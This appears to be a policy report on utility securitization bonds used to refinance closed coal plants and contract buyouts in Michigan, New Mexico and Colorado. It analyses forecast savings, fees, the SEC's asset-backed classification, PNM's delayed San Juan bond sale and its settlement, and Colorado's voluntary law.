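The benefit of the longer term depends on the discount rate, while the benefit of the lower interest rate, in the second column, hardly does. The industrial customers argued that longer bonds made sense even if customers' own cost of money differed from 7.4 percent. On these forecasts, that holds as long as the discount rate is above about 2.8 percent.

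The 7.4 percent figure is what the utility pays to raise money, and its customers may not value a delay at the same rate. A household with credit card debt would gain a lot from a lower bill now, while a retired couple with savings might gain nothing, or lose. Using the utility's discount rate therefore favors long repayment periods, and the commission's choice looks cautious rather than wrong. The choice also mattered less once interest rates rose. If both terms had carried 5.3 percent interest, the extra six years would have added about $4.2 million to the saving per $100 million at the 7.4 percent discount rate, half as much as in the forecast.

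### Borrowing to pay for last year's fuel

For Karn, even a short bond saves money because customers would otherwise pay the utility a return on the balance. But customers normally pay for fuel at cost, soon after the utility burns it. Without the seven-year bonds that Virginia approved in 2026, Dominion Energy's customers would ordinarily have paid the previous year's unrecovered gas costs within 12 months, according to IEEFA's *Time to put the brakes on Dominion’s fuel cost securitizations*.

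Suppose the bonds pay 5 percent interest. For every $100 million of fuel costs, customers would pay $17.3 million a year, or $121 million in total. The bonds therefore add $21 million to the cost, ignoring any interest customers would otherwise pay on the fuel balance over the usual 12 months. Nearly all the relief comes from paying later, because the bonds don't replace a large shareholder return.

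A test like Michigan's might not catch this. At a discount rate of 7.4 percent, the seven-year payments have a present value of $91.9 million, compared with $93.1 million for a single payment of $100 million a year from now. The bonds would pass the test, showing a small saving, even though customers would pay a fifth more in total.

IEEFA's complaint about hidden costs seems fair. Fuel is a yearly expense, unlike closing a coal plant, so if Dominion kept using bonds to cover it, customers could end up paying for several years' gas at the same time. Some households may still reasonably prefer the loan to a sudden jump in their bills.

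### Fees and the choice of underwriter

Consumers Energy forecast $11.6 million in upfront costs, with about $8.6 million for issuing the bonds and $3 million for retiring existing ones. These costs ended up taking about $7.3 million, or 1.1 percent, out of the $646 million sale. Costs of that size are tolerable on a large issue but could be a serious problem on a small one, because much of the legal, auditing and registration work has to be done whatever the size. A $100 million issue at 5.3 percent over eight years saves only $7.9 million before fees.

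The interest rate matters more than the fees. For Karn, lowering the rate by a tenth of a percentage point would save customers about $2.4 million in present value, more than double the $1 million that the commission cut from the utility's fee estimate. The rate depends partly on the underwriters, the banks that buy the bonds from the issuer and resell them to investors. A higher rate makes the bonds easier to resell, but customers, not the utility, pay the extra interest.

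This worried the Attorney General, because Consumers Energy planned to use Citigroup as both its financial adviser and an underwriter, without competitive bidding. An adviser is supposed to push for the lowest rate, and the Attorney General argued that a bank earning fees from both jobs might not push very hard. The utility replied that few banks knew this market well, that Citigroup would refund part of its advisory fee if it also got the underwriting, and that most such sales worked this way. The Attorney General pointed out that the utility had offered no evidence that its approach was cheaper than competitive bidding.

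Citigroup did end up with both roles, representing the underwriters when Consumers Energy signed the underwriting agreement in December 2023. Without a competing bid, it is hard to know whether customers paid too much. The Attorney General's concern still seems reasonable, because a utility that passes on the whole interest bill has little reason to haggle over it.

### Corporate bond or asset-backed security?

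State officials and consumer advocates think customers also pay too much because of how the financial industry labels the bonds. Repayment of an ordinary corporate bond depends on a company's business, while repayment of an asset-backed security depends on a pool of assets, typically loans such as mortgages, that a separate entity holds. Many investment funds follow an index of corporate bonds and have little reason to buy anything outside it. If the asset-backed label keeps utility bonds out of the index, fewer investors compete for them, and the issuer may have to offer a higher rate.

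In 1997 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, compared the bonds to normal corporate debt. Bloomberg, which runs widely used bond indexes, treated them as corporate bonds until 2022, when it moved them to the asset-backed category. SEC staff also treated them as asset-backed in guidance published in July 2024. Under the revised guidance (SEC 2025), the bonds "meet the definition" of an asset-backed security if the issuer is a stand-alone entity.

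In a May 2025 letter published by NASUCA (2025), the national association of state consumer advocates, the governors of Colorado and North Carolina, several utility commissioners and other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw the guidance. They cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the label had added more than $3 billion in interest to bonds sold between 2022 and 2024. They didn't express this as a difference in yield, so it is hard to compare the figure with other bonds or to separate the label's effect from other causes.

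Some evidence suggests that buyers are getting a bargain. Saber Partners' *NASUCA Update* (2025), a presentation by a firm that advises state regulators on these bonds, quotes a market report describing "outsize yields" and an "extremely concentrated" group of buyers. The Karn bonds came to market after Bloomberg's change, and the utility registered them on the SEC's form for asset-backed securities. If we assume the label added half a percentage point to their rate, it cost customers about $12 million in present value, compared with a total estimated saving of $40 million or less.

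The legal argument depends on whether the right to the charge is a "self-liquidating" asset, meaning one that turns into cash by its own terms. A mortgage qualifies because the borrower already owes the money. NASUCA's *Comment on SEC Concept Release on Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities* (2025) argues that the charge does not, because nobody owes it until they use electricity, and the utility has to keep delivering power and recalculating the charge. If service in the area stopped for good, there would be nothing to collect.

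The SEC holds that the bonds satisfy the core principles of the definition of asset-backed securities. It exempted the bonds from some requirements for such securities in the rules it adopted after the financial crisis, and its staff take this as a sign that the bonds belong in that category. The officials call this reasoning circular, because the industry had asked for the exemptions only as a precaution.

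The officials have a good point about the wording, since a right to bill people for future electricity is not much like a pool of existing loans. The SEC also has a case, because the charge is legally separate from the utility.

The label has practical effects on utilities trying to sell bonds. Kentucky's commission had required Kentucky Power to market its bonds as corporate debt. In January 2025, SEC staff told the utility to remove passages suggesting that the bonds were not asset-backed. Instead of arguing, the utility asked the state commission to change its order, and the commission agreed two weeks later. A dispute with the SEC could have delayed the sale and exposed customers to a rise in interest rates.

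In a September 2025 concept release, which invites comments before any formal proposal, the SEC (2025) then asked more broadly whether to revise its definitions of an asset-backed security. One reason to do so, according to a National Law Review summary, is that utility bonds with nearly identical risks can face different disclosure rules depending on how the issuer is set up. A single definition might simplify the rules, but it wouldn't bring back corporate bond buyers if it still classified these bonds as asset-backed.

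*Utility group EEI backs recovery bond reclassification that drives up electric bills* (Sturgis, September 2026) reports that the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, has asked the SEC to keep the present classification. Officials who represent the utilities' customers disagree. Utilities benefit from a familiar process and a quick sale, while customers pay any extra interest.

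## Michigan: repeated use of a law written for another purpose

The Karn bonds rely on Public Act 142, which Michigan enacted on June 5, 2000, as part of opening its power market to competition. The Michigan Public Service Commission had set out a framework for that market on June 5, 1997. By early November 2000, it had authorized bonds for both of the state's large utilities. Detroit Edison, now called DTE Electric, could sell up to $1.774 billion, according to the commission's *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (2021). That is about as much as the commission authorized in bonds for closed power plants between 2013 and 2023.

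Coal plants became eligible through the act's definition of "qualified costs", which includes regulatory assets "as determined by the commission". In 2013 the commission held that it could declare a plant's undepreciated balance a regulatory asset in the same order that authorized the bonds. The Michigan Court of Appeals had already accepted that reasoning for power plants. Whether a closed plant qualifies is therefore largely up to the commission, although the bonds must still pass the act's cost tests.

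### What the act allows and rules out

Only a utility can apply for a financing order. A consumer or environmental group that wants a coal plant refinanced has to persuade the utility to apply, or get a promise from it in another case.

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Public Service Commission (Excerpt)* limits the utility to collecting the charge for 15 years. This leaves about 14 years for scheduled payments, because the bond terms reserve at least a year for late collections. The limit matters for plants with many years of depreciation left. Suppose customers owe $100 million over 20 years at a 7.4 percent return, and 14-year bonds at 6 percent replace that debt. The first-year payment falls from $12.4 million to $10.8 million. Customers then pay more than they would have under ordinary rates from the sixth year to the fourteenth, and nothing in the last six years of the original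 schedule.

The ninety-day deadline keeps these cases short. The commission took 88 days to issue its 2013 order, 90 to decide Karn and 89 to decide DTE's 2021 application. A utility can prepare for as long as it likes before it applies, but its opponents have to make their case within the ninety days. In the 2021 case, they filed their testimony sixteen days after the judge admitted them to the case. Daniel Scripps, the commission's chair, called such cases "a little tricky" for this reason, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2023).

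The utility may use the proceeds only to retire debt and equity, so money for laid-off workers, replacement power or a town that has lost its largest taxpayer has to come from other sources.

Two less prominent provisions could help customers. The commission can hire its own financial advisers and add their fees to the costs the bonds cover, which would partly address the Attorney General's concern about Citigroup's two roles. It can also let a utility replace its bonds with cheaper ones if interest rates fall, but again only if the utility asks.

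### Five orders in ten years

The table lists the orders since 2013. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the savings are present values forecast before any bonds went on sale.

| Order | Utility | Costs covered | Bonds | Forecast saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Consumers Energy | Seven coal and three gas units | up to 389.6 | about 100 |
| 2017 | Consumers Energy | Ending the Palisades nuclear contract | up to 142 (never sold) | about 137, from cheaper power |
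| 2020 | Consumers Energy | Karn Units 1 and 2 | up to 688.3 | about 126 |
| 2021 | DTE | River Rouge coal plant, tree trimming | up to 235.8 | 27 |
| 2023 | DTE | St. Clair and Trenton Channel coal plants | 601.6 | at least 51.5 |

The units in the 2013 case were at three sites, Cobb, Weadock and Whiting. Consumers Energy chose to close them early because environmental rules had changed, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The utility claimed a saving of about $135 million, and the commission cut that estimate by $35 million. The bonds, issued in 2014, also covered the expected cost of demolishing the units, so "qualified costs" can include money a utility has not yet spent.

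In 2021 DTE applied to recover two unrelated costs together: the $73.2 million left on the books for River Rouge and $156.9 million for extra tree trimming around its power lines. It had financed part of both balances at no cost, with taxes that were not yet due, and it proposed to collect that part through a separate surcharge without interest. Bonds would cover the rest, about $184 million with fees. The commission instead authorized up to $235.8 million in bonds (Daily Energy Insider, *Michigan PSC approves $235.8M securitization of costs*), enough to cover both balances in full. Customers would then pay interest on money that DTE had offered to collect without it, though the freed tax money would presumably lower the cost of DTE's other investments.

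Based on its smaller request, DTE forecast savings of $12.5 million on River Rouge and $14.5 million on tree trimming. The tree-trimming figure looks doubtful because it compares the bonds with a cost customers were not yet paying. The commission knew DTE planned to refinance the tree-trimming balance with bonds, so it had been letting DTE earn only its short-term borrowing rate on that balance. DTE instead calculated the saving against the cost of long-term debt and equity, reasoning that it would need permanent financing if it sold no bonds. DTE may be right about that need, but customers were still paying only the short-term rate.

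Combining the two costs also required a separate charge for each. Customers who buy power from another supplier still use DTE's wires, so they pay for the tree trimming but not for River Rouge. DTE also proposed repaying the plant's costs over 14 years, to match the plant's remaining depreciation schedule, and the tree-trimming costs over five, to match the company's trimming cycle.

DTE's $601.6 million bond sale closed on November 1, 2023. Hunton Andrews Kurth, the law firm that advised DTE, says the money covers the remaining book value of St. Clair and Trenton Channel. Half the bonds pay 5.97 percent and half pay 6.09 percent, according to DTE Electric Securitization Funding II's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2023), and the last payment is due in September 2037. On that schedule, customers will pay about $295 million in interest.

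DTE's bond sale was only slightly smaller than Consumers Energy's sale for Karn a month later, but DTE's customers pay about $65 million a year in principal and interest, compared with about $115 million for Consumers Energy's customers, mostly because DTE's repayment period is longer. Customers in the 2030s will therefore be paying for two plants that closed before the commission approved the bonds.

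Investors who bought the bonds because they favor closing coal plants got few assurances. DTE Electric's *Amendment No. 1 to Form SF-1 Registration Statement* (2023) warns that the closures may not meet anyone's environmental criteria and that failing to use the money as described would not count as a default. State law still restricts how DTE may use the money.

### Buying out a contract

The act explicitly allows bonds for buying out a contract to purchase power. In 2007 Consumers Energy sold the Palisades nuclear plant to Entergy, another power company, and agreed to buy the plant's electricity until 2022. By 2016 the contract cost more than power on the open market. The two companies agreed that Consumers Energy would pay $172 million to end the contract in 2018 and Entergy would then shut the plant.

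The companies estimated that Consumers Energy's customers would save $344 million on power, and set the price by splitting that saving in half. The Michigan Public Service Commission accepted the split but not the estimate, according to its *MPSC Issue Brief Palisades Nuclear Plant*. The companies had left out the cost of the transmission congestion that closing an 800-megawatt plant would cause, and had discounted future savings at only 4 percent a year. With congestion included and a discount rate of 7.65 percent, the estimated saving fell to $273.3 million and Entergy's half to $136.6 million. The commission also cut the $12.6 million requested for transaction costs to $5.5 million.

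Both companies said they were reviewing the decision (Tomich, 2017, *Mich.’s Palisades plant moves closer to closure*). Consumers Energy then chose not to sell the bonds and kept buying the power until the contract ended. The most likely reason is the smaller sum. To complete the deal, either Consumers Energy's shareholders would have had to cover the missing $35 million or Entergy would have had to accept less.

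Palisades is the Michigan case most like paying a compute owner to stop. The money would have gone to a separate company for shutting a working plant, whereas a utility that closes its own coal plant recovers money it has already invested. The commission could limit what customers paid, but it could not decide whether Palisades closed. The price of a buyout also depends on the forecast used to set it, and in this case changing two assumptions cut the payment by a fifth.

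Palisades employed about 600 people, and the companies offered $10 million to help nearby communities. That offer was separate from the $172 million, and Public Act 142 created no fund that could add to the $10 million.

### How Karn's closure was decided

Since 2016, Michigan has required each regulated utility to file an integrated resource plan, which forecasts demand over twenty years and sets out how the utility will meet it. The commission approves a plan if it is the "most reasonable and prudent" way to meet that demand. Consumers Energy filed the first such plan in June 2018, proposing to close Karn Units 1 and 2. After a full hearing, most of the parties settled, and the commission approved their agreement on June 7, 2019.

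The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Issue Brief* (2019) lists the main terms. Consumers Energy would close the units in 2023 and seek bonds for the balance. It would replace their output with renewable power and programs to reduce demand, and hold yearly auctions for new capacity, of which it could own no more than half. It would also earn a payment on power bought from other companies, which normally brings a utility no profit. The bonds would end shareholders' return on nearly $700 million, but the other terms may have made that loss easier to accept.

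Two solar industry parties opposed the agreement. Large industrial customers supported it, even though their association told Canary Media that closing Karn early was of "questionable benefit to ratepayers". Testimony in the later bond case gives that doubt some support. A Consumers Energy witness testified that from 2015 to 2019 the two units' electricity was worth $46.4 million more than it cost to produce, and he valued their capacity at about $42 million for the year from mid-2020. These figures don't show that the closure was a mistake, because they leave out the capital spending needed to keep the old units running until 2031.

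Consumers Energy filed the bond application fifteen months after the settlement. The agreement had set a deadline of May 31, 2023, the same month the utility expected to close the units. The commission's summary of the agreement includes no condition that would have kept Karn open if the commission refused the bonds. But the parties negotiated the closure and the financing together, and the prospect of cheaper financing may have helped them agree on a date.

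DTE's plants had also closed before the commission approved the bonds. River Rouge stopped running on May 31, 2021, about three weeks before the order, and Scripps described the plants in the 2023 case as already retired.

Resource plans have continued to set closing dates. A settlement scheduled the Campbell plant to close in 2025 (Michigan Public Service Commission, *MPSC approves Consumers IRP takes steps improve capacity*, 2022). DTE agreed to retire two units of its Monroe plant by the end of 2028 and the other two by the end of 2032 (Michigan Public Service Commission, *Commission approves settlement agreement on DTE Electric Co integrated resource plan*, 2023).

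### Savings that nobody has audited

Michigan's record is good evidence that a commission can approve these bonds quickly and repeatedly, for different utilities and kinds of cost. The commission has also cut requests it found too generous. The evidence on savings is much weaker, because every official figure is a forecast.

The Michigan Public Service Commission checks some things after a sale. In one DTE order, it required quarterly reports on the proceeds until DTE had spent them all, including which debt DTE had retired. It also told DTE to watch for a fall in interest rates that might make refinancing worthwhile. The yearly true-up is a check on whether the charge will bring in the right amount. When the commission reviewed the 2014 bonds in July 2025, its staff confirmed that the calculations were accurate and followed the approved method. Nobody had to compare what customers had paid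 with what they would have paid without the bonds.

The forecast savings are easy to misread. The Citizens Utility Board of Michigan's *Securitization cases* gives the expected saving on Karn as $126 million a year, but that was the total over the life of the bonds. The consumer group may have copied the mistake from the Michigan Public Service Commission, which also called the saving "annual" when it summarized the utility's application. For the 2013 case, the commission's *Issue Brief* attributes the saving of more than $100 million to the bonds and the early closures together, while Akin Gump describes it as a saving on financing alone. The difference matters because cheaper power would have saved customers money however the utility financed the old plants.

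A full audit would require guessing how long the old balance would have stayed in rates and whether a later commission would have cut it, but a rougher check seems feasible. The utility knows what it has collected, and the commission sets the cost of capital in each rate case, so the utility could recalculate the ordinary payments using the rates that actually applied. The 2014 bonds would be a good place to start because customers have been paying for them for about twelve of the planned fourteen years.

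## New Mexico: the plant closed and the bonds came later

Michigan's commission applied an old law to coal plants, but New Mexico's legislature wrote a new one, the Energy Transition Act of 2019, largely for one plant, the San Juan Generating Station near Farmington. Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM), the state's largest utility, had planned since 2017 to close the plant by mid-2022. Under the act, customers were supposed to stop paying the plant's costs when it shut and start paying a smaller bond charge. The last unit closed in September 2022, but PNM didn't sell the bonds until November 2023 and kept collecting the old rates in the meantime.

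### What the act offered, and to whom

The act combined bonds with targets for clean power. According to *Fiscal Impact Report* (Iglesias, 2019), an analysis for the legislature, the act required utilities to get 40 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025, 50 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040, and all of it from carbon-free sources by 2045. It also required the state to limit coal plants' carbon dioxide emissions from 2023, at a level that San Juan could not meet while burning coal.

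To use the bonds, a utility first had to ask the state's Public Regulation Commission for permission to "abandon" a coal plant, meaning to stop using it to serve customers. The bonds could cover the plant's undepreciated balance, the cleanup of the mine, and up to $20 million for severance pay and job training. The utility also had to give 5.5 percent of the amount financed to three state funds for displaced workers, economic development and Native American communities, a requirement with no equivalent in Michigan's law.

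In return, PNM would recover its whole balance. It had recovered only half when it closed San Juan's Units 2 and 3. For Units 1 and 4, Iglesias estimated that customers would pay $27 million a year if PNM recovered the full balance with bonds, and $45 million a year if it did so through ordinary rates. Recovering half the balance through ordinary rates would have cost them only $22.5 million a year. By the same figures, bonds for half the balance would have cost about $13.5 million a year, but the act allowed the cheaper financing only with full recovery.

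The act required the commission to approve any complete application, even if it thought the cost estimates unreasonable, and approval was automatic if the commission missed the deadline. The commission also couldn't make a utility use the bonds. The Attorney General's office warned that the bill "allows the utility to self-regulate". The commission's staff wanted the power to add conditions to protect customers and to review the financing costs after the bonds were sold.

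New Energy Economy, a clean-energy group that wanted coal plants closed, also objected to the loss of review. The state Supreme Court rejected its first challenge without giving reasons, according to OK Energy Today's *New Mexico Supreme Court rules against environmental group* (2019). The best defense of the act is that guaranteed cost recovery makes a utility less likely to resist closing a plant, but this mattered less at San Juan, which PNM already planned to leave.

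### From the financing order to the closure

PNM applied in July 2019. In January 2020 the state Supreme Court ruled on how the commission should apply the new act, and the governor welcomed the decision as confirmation that the act was "the law of the land" (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, *Governor issues statement on Supreme Court decision*, 2020).

The commission issued its financing order on April 1, 2020, authorizing up to $360.1 million in bonds. *Motion for Declaratory Order and Supporting Brief* (2023), by the New Mexico Attorney General and Western Resource Advocates, PNM's later opponents, gives the most detailed account of what PNM promised. About $283 million of the bond money was for the undepreciated balance. PNM expected an interest rate of around 3.38 percent and payments of $23 million a year for 25 years. It said the issuer would sell the bonds "as promptly as possible"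 after the closure and the necessary approvals, probably in 2022.

New Energy Economy and another group appealed the financing order. In January 2022 the New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously rejected their constitutional arguments and upheld the order, according to the New Mexico Courts' *NM Supreme Court affirms financing order* (2022). The court's opinion, *Citizens for Fair Rates and the Environment v. NMPRC* (2022), lists two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and Western Resource Advocates, on the same side as PNM, though Western Resource Advocates would soon oppose PNM.

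San Juan's Unit 1 closed on June 30, 2022, and Unit 4 closed on September 30. Before either closed, PNM had decided to delay issuing the bonds until early 2024, when it expected new general rates to take effect. Until then, its customers would keep paying rates that included the plant's costs.

On June 29, 2022, the commission ruled that this plan violated the act, which it read as requiring PNM to issue the bonds "close to the abandonment" of the plant. It ordered PNM to credit customers for the San Juan costs still in their rates. The commission estimated that PNM would otherwise keep about $134 million because of the delay. PNM appealed the next day, and the state Supreme Court suspended the credits while it considered the case.

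### The arguments over the delay

PNM argued that it had no deadline to break. The act required only an "estimate" of when the bonds would be issued, and a PNM executive testified that nothing in the financing order set a date. The company said it timed its borrowing to suit its capital and business needs, and it wanted the bonds to coincide with the new rates. It also aimed to sell them in October or early November 2023 because investors in such bonds are less active between Thanksgiving and the end of the year.

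On appeal, PNM disputed the commission's power to order a credit before the bonds existed and outside a general rate case. There is some logic to this, because a general rate case considers all of a utility's costs together. A commission that removes one cost that has fallen, while ignoring others that have risen, could leave the utility short of money.

PNM may also have expected waiting to cost little, since in April 2022 its bond expert cited a forecast that yields on top-rated corporate bonds would fall to 2.80 percent by December 2023. But neither the forecast nor the Thanksgiving lull explains why PNM needed to wait more than a year. It could have begun the securities filings and the rating process before the plant closed.

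In March 2023 the Attorney General and Western Resource Advocates asked the commission to declare that PNM had lost its right to issue the bonds. They argued that the commission had approved the bonds as PNM requested, and that PNM had asked to issue them around the time the plant closed. The act also required PNM to pay into the state funds within thirty days of receiving the bond money, which would make little sense if that money could arrive years after the layoffs.

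Their most convincing argument was that if PNM could wait as long as it liked, it could in principle collect the whole balance twice, first through ordinary rates and then through bonds. The act fixed the amount that PNM could recover through bonds at the undepreciated balance on the day the plant closed. Customers were still paying for depreciation on San Juan through PNM's old rates, but what they paid after that day wouldn't reduce the bonds.

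PNM's testimony in another case also hurt its position. In September 2021, its policy chief described plans to leave a second coal plant at the end of 2024. She said that under the act, the bonds would follow "very soon thereafter", in early January 2025.

The remedy that the Attorney General and Western Resource Advocates proposed was risky for customers. Without the bonds, PNM could have asked to recover the balance through ordinary rates, with a higher return. The commission might or might not have refused part of that request.

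### No date for the bonds, and no date for the credit

The act and the financing order assumed that the plant would close and the bonds would be sold at the same time. In the 2019 hearings, a witness for large customers proposed removing San Juan's costs from rates automatically on the day the plant closed. PNM agreed to credit customers for those costs, but only once it started collecting the bond charge. Because PNM controlled the date of the bond sale, it also controlled when customers stopped paying for San Juan, and it collected more money with each month of delay.

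A fixed issue date would have prevented this, although it might have forced PNM to sell the bonds in a bad market. It seems safer to start the credit on the day the plant closes, whether or not the bonds are ready. The utility would then bear the cost of waiting but could still choose when to sell. Michigan's Karn order has a similar weakness because it tied the credit to the start of the new charge.

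If the legislature had given the commission the power to add conditions, as its staff asked in 2019, the commission could have included such a rule in the financing order. The act already let the commission hire a specialist lawyer, at customers' expense, to review the bonds, but it never did.

### What the settlement gave back

PNM and its opponents settled in August 2023. PNM's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Abeyance and Remand to Implement Settlement* (2023) includes the full agreement, which had four main terms:

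- PNM would give customers $115 million in bill credits over twelve months.
- If the bonds' average interest rate exceeded 5.5 percent, PNM would refund the difference. For a rate below 6 percent, it would pay the present value of the whole difference as an additional credit. Above 6 percent, it would spread the refunds over the life of the bonds.
- PNM could not charge customers for its legal costs in the dispute, which it had earlier put at $734,390.
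- The other parties accepted PNM's right to issue the bonds, and PNM would drop its appeal.

The last term mattered to PNM because investors would hesitate to buy bonds that the Attorney General considered unlawful. The commission approved the settlement on September 21, 2023. The approval order reaffirmed that the financing order was irrevocable and that the state pledge remained in force, as PNM's law firm, Miller Stratvert, noted in its *Opinion Concerning New Mexico Constitutional Issues Pertaining to Energy Transition Bonds* (2023).

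The credits averaged $9.28 a month for households, about 11 percent of a typical bill, according to the company announcement in Grant County Beat's *PNM and parties reach unanimous settlement agreement*. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, called the settlement "a great achievement for all parties".

PNM Energy Transition Bond Company I sold $343.2 million in bonds on November 15, 2023. About half pay 5.643 percent and the rest pay 6.028 percent, with the last payment due in August 2048, according to its *Free Writing Prospectus, dated November 7, 2023* (2023). The average rate was 5.91 percent, above the cap, and the additional credit was $13.6 million, according to PNM's *San Juan ETA Settlement Credit and Excess Interest Rate Credit* (2024), a page of its official price list. In November 2024, PNM still had $4.9 million of the combined credits to pay,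 which it scheduled for December.

The next table shows how much the timing affected the interest rate. The 2022 rates come from PNM's reports to the commission. The payments, in millions of dollars, assume $343.2 million repaid in equal yearly installments over 25 years.

| Rate | Percent | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| PNM's forecast in 2019 | 3.38 | 20.6 |
| July 29, 2022, a month after Unit 1 closed | 4.675 | 23.6 |
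| October 28, 2022, a month after Unit 4 closed | 5.92 | 26.6 |
| Bonds as sold, November 2023 | 5.91 | 26.6 |
| After PNM's refund | 5.5 | 25.6 |

Rising interest rates made the bonds much more expensive than forecast, but most of the rise came before PNM could have sold them. Under the financing order, PNM planned to sell the bonds after the whole plant had closed, and four weeks after the closure the interest rate was almost exactly what PNM got a year later. With the refund, customers were slightly better off than if PNM had sold in late October 2022. The Attorney General's complaint about interest therefore looks weaker in hindsight than the complaint about the old rates.

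Customers recovered most of what they were owed for the old rates. The $115 million they got back is 86 percent of the commission's $134 million estimate, which assumed a slightly longer delay. But PNM had use of the money for about a year, and anyone who left its territory before the credits began in October 2023 got nothing back.

Customers will also pay about $315 million in interest over nearly 25 years, almost as much as the issuer borrowed. Underwriting and other initial costs came to $7.8 million, or 2.3 percent of the sale, which was twice the percentage for the much larger Karn bond issue.

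### The October 2025 filing

In October 2025 PNM filed a routine true-up, which New Mexico requires every six months. The filing set new charges starting November 15, 2025. It was labeled a "corrected" Energy Transition Act financing order, but it did not change the 2020 order.

In the six months to August 2025, the charge and interest on the cash balance brought in $11.5 million, about $2.2 million less than the bonds needed. A surplus from earlier periods covered the gap with $2.9 million left, so PNM planned to bill $25.0 million for the coming year. By the next true-up the surplus had shrunk, and PNM's *Energy Transition Charges* (2026) raised the planned billing to $26.4 million from May 2026.

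Most households now pay $1.96 a month, and those using more than 900 kilowatt-hours pay $4.26. These charges are fixed, so a household with solar panels can't avoid the basic charge by buying less electricity, as it partly can in Michigan. PNM's 2025 filing lists a charge of zero for Meta, a very large customer, apparently because the formula assigns none of the cost of PNM's generating capacity to Meta's special renewable-energy rate. Hemlock Semiconductor had sought a similar exemption in Michigan and lost.

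The yearly billing is close to the $27 million Iglesias forecast in 2019, even though the interest rate is higher. One reason may be a longer repayment period. At the 3.5 percent interest Iglesias assumed, $27 million a year would have paid off the expected $320 million in about sixteen years.

### Money for workers and towns

The Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *NM Supreme Court Rules ETA Constitutional* says that in January 2022 community groups expected $40 million for the area around San Juan. That roughly matches the $20 million limit on severance and training plus the 5.5 percent for the state funds. If the state funds got their shares of the full $360.1 million, they received about $12.1 million for displaced workers, $5.9 million for economic development and $1.8 million for Native American communities.

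The delay could have held up this money too, but PNM advanced it to the state agencies and mine workers and later repaid itself from the bonds. PNM had wanted customers to cover $1.37 million for the cost of the advance, but gave up that claim in the settlement. Because the act tied the state funds to the bond sale, workers depended on the company's willingness to pay early.

The sums are small compared with the losses. A 2019 study cited by Iglesias projected that closing the plant and its mine would eliminate about 450 jobs. Employees earned about $85,000 a year on average, so the $40 million is roughly one year's pay for those jobs. The study also projected that the county, the local school district and the community college would lose $8.6 million in property tax. The plant and mine had supplied about half of the school district's property tax revenue. To replace some of that revenue,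 the act required new power sources to be located in the same school district, as far as reliability allowed.

*Section 62-18-16*, as published by LegalFix, allows the worker fund to pay for apprenticeships and retraining, and allows local and tribal governments to use it for economic development. No published evaluation seems to show how many of the displaced workers found new jobs or what they earn now, so it is hard to say whether the money did more than help them through the first year.

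### Four Corners: leaving a plant that stays open

PNM also tried to use the act to leave the Four Corners coal plant, of which it owned 13 percent. It proposed to transfer its share to the Navajo Transitional Energy Company, which owned the mine that supplied all the plant's coal, and to pay that company $75 million. PNM wanted $300 million in bonds to recover its own investment, according to OK Energy Today's *NM Supreme Court Denies Electric Utility Abandonment Plan of Coal-Burning Facility* (2023).

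Environmental groups objected that the plant would keep running, and that customers would repay investments PNM should never have made. The first objection is serious because the act ties the bonds to a utility abandoning a plant, which it can do by transferring its share to another owner. A company that sells coal to the plant has a strong reason to keep it open. A buyout of AI chips would have the same problem if the owner could take the money and pass the chips to another user.

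The commission rejected the plan. PNM appealed in January 2022, and the state Supreme Court ruled against it in July 2023. The court appears to have done so mainly because PNM hadn't adequately identified the power that would replace its share. If so, the case did not settle whether customers can be made to finance a utility's exit from a plant that keeps burning coal.

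## Colorado: a law that waited for utilities to apply

Colorado has had a law for coal-plant bonds since May 2019, but its utilities do not appear to have sold any bonds for a coal plant under it. The evidence is indirect. The state's Public Utilities Commission had chosen Saber Partners as an adviser on such bonds by 2023, but press reports on a 2026 attempt to make the bonds compulsory mentioned savings in other states and no sale in Colorado. The most likely explanation is that the law lets utilities decide whether to apply, and applying would reduce their profit.

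### How the law passed and what it covers

The first bill reached the legislature in 2017. The House passed it 37 to 28, and a Senate committee killed it two days later, 3 to 2 (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorado Energy Impact Assistance Act*, 2017). A second bill with the same name would have required a utility to give 15 percent of the expected saving to a new state authority, to help laid-off workers and towns that lost tax revenue. At least half of that help would normally have gone directly to workers. A Senate committee shelved this bill 6 to 0 on April 25, 2019 (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorado Energy Impact Assistance Act*, 2019).

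The idea probably still had support after the unanimous vote, because eight days later the legislature passed a version of it inside a larger bill. Colorado's commission expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and the bill that renewed it in 2019 also created the Colorado Energy Impact Bond Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Sunset Public Utilities Commission* (2019) requires the bonds to have a rating of at least AA or Aa2, just below the top grade, and lets them run for up to 32 years. Michigan lets utilities collect the charge for only 15 years.

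The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1326* (2026), which proposed to amend the act, reproduces much of its wording. Bonds can cover a closed power plant's undepreciated balance and the costs of dismantling the plant, restoring the site and paying off related debt. They can also pay for protection against wildfires and extreme weather. The commission may approve, change or reject an application, so it has more freedom than its counterparts in Michigan and New Mexico.

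The act makes money for workers and towns optional, and the commission has to approve it. The financing order can require the utility to pay it by the day the plant closes, whereas in New Mexico the workers depended on PNM to advance the money. A separate part of the 2019 law requires a utility that proposes to close a plant to estimate the effect on its workforce.

The order must also specify when the utility will issue the bonds. The same requirement in New Mexico would have settled much of the argument over San Juan. But, as in New Mexico, the utility lowers its ordinary rates only when the bond charge begins.

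None of this happens until a utility applies, and the act leaves that decision to the utility's "sole discretion". If the utility chooses ordinary rates over bonds, the commission may not refuse to let it recover the cost of a closed plant solely for that reason. So a commission that thinks bonds would be cheaper can't push a utility to use them by threatening to disallow that cost.

### What the utility gives up

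As an illustration, suppose a utility closes a plant with a $500 million balance. Half the money came from shareholders, who earn 9.5 percent, and half from lenders, who earn 4.5 percent. The utility pays 25 percent income tax on its profit, and bonds would carry 5.5 percent interest. The table shows what customers pay in the first year, in millions of dollars, excluding repayment of the balance.

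| | Ordinary rates | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' profit | 23.8 | 0 |
| Income tax on that profit | 7.9 | 0 |
| Interest | 11.3 | 27.5 |
| Total | 42.9 | 27.5 |

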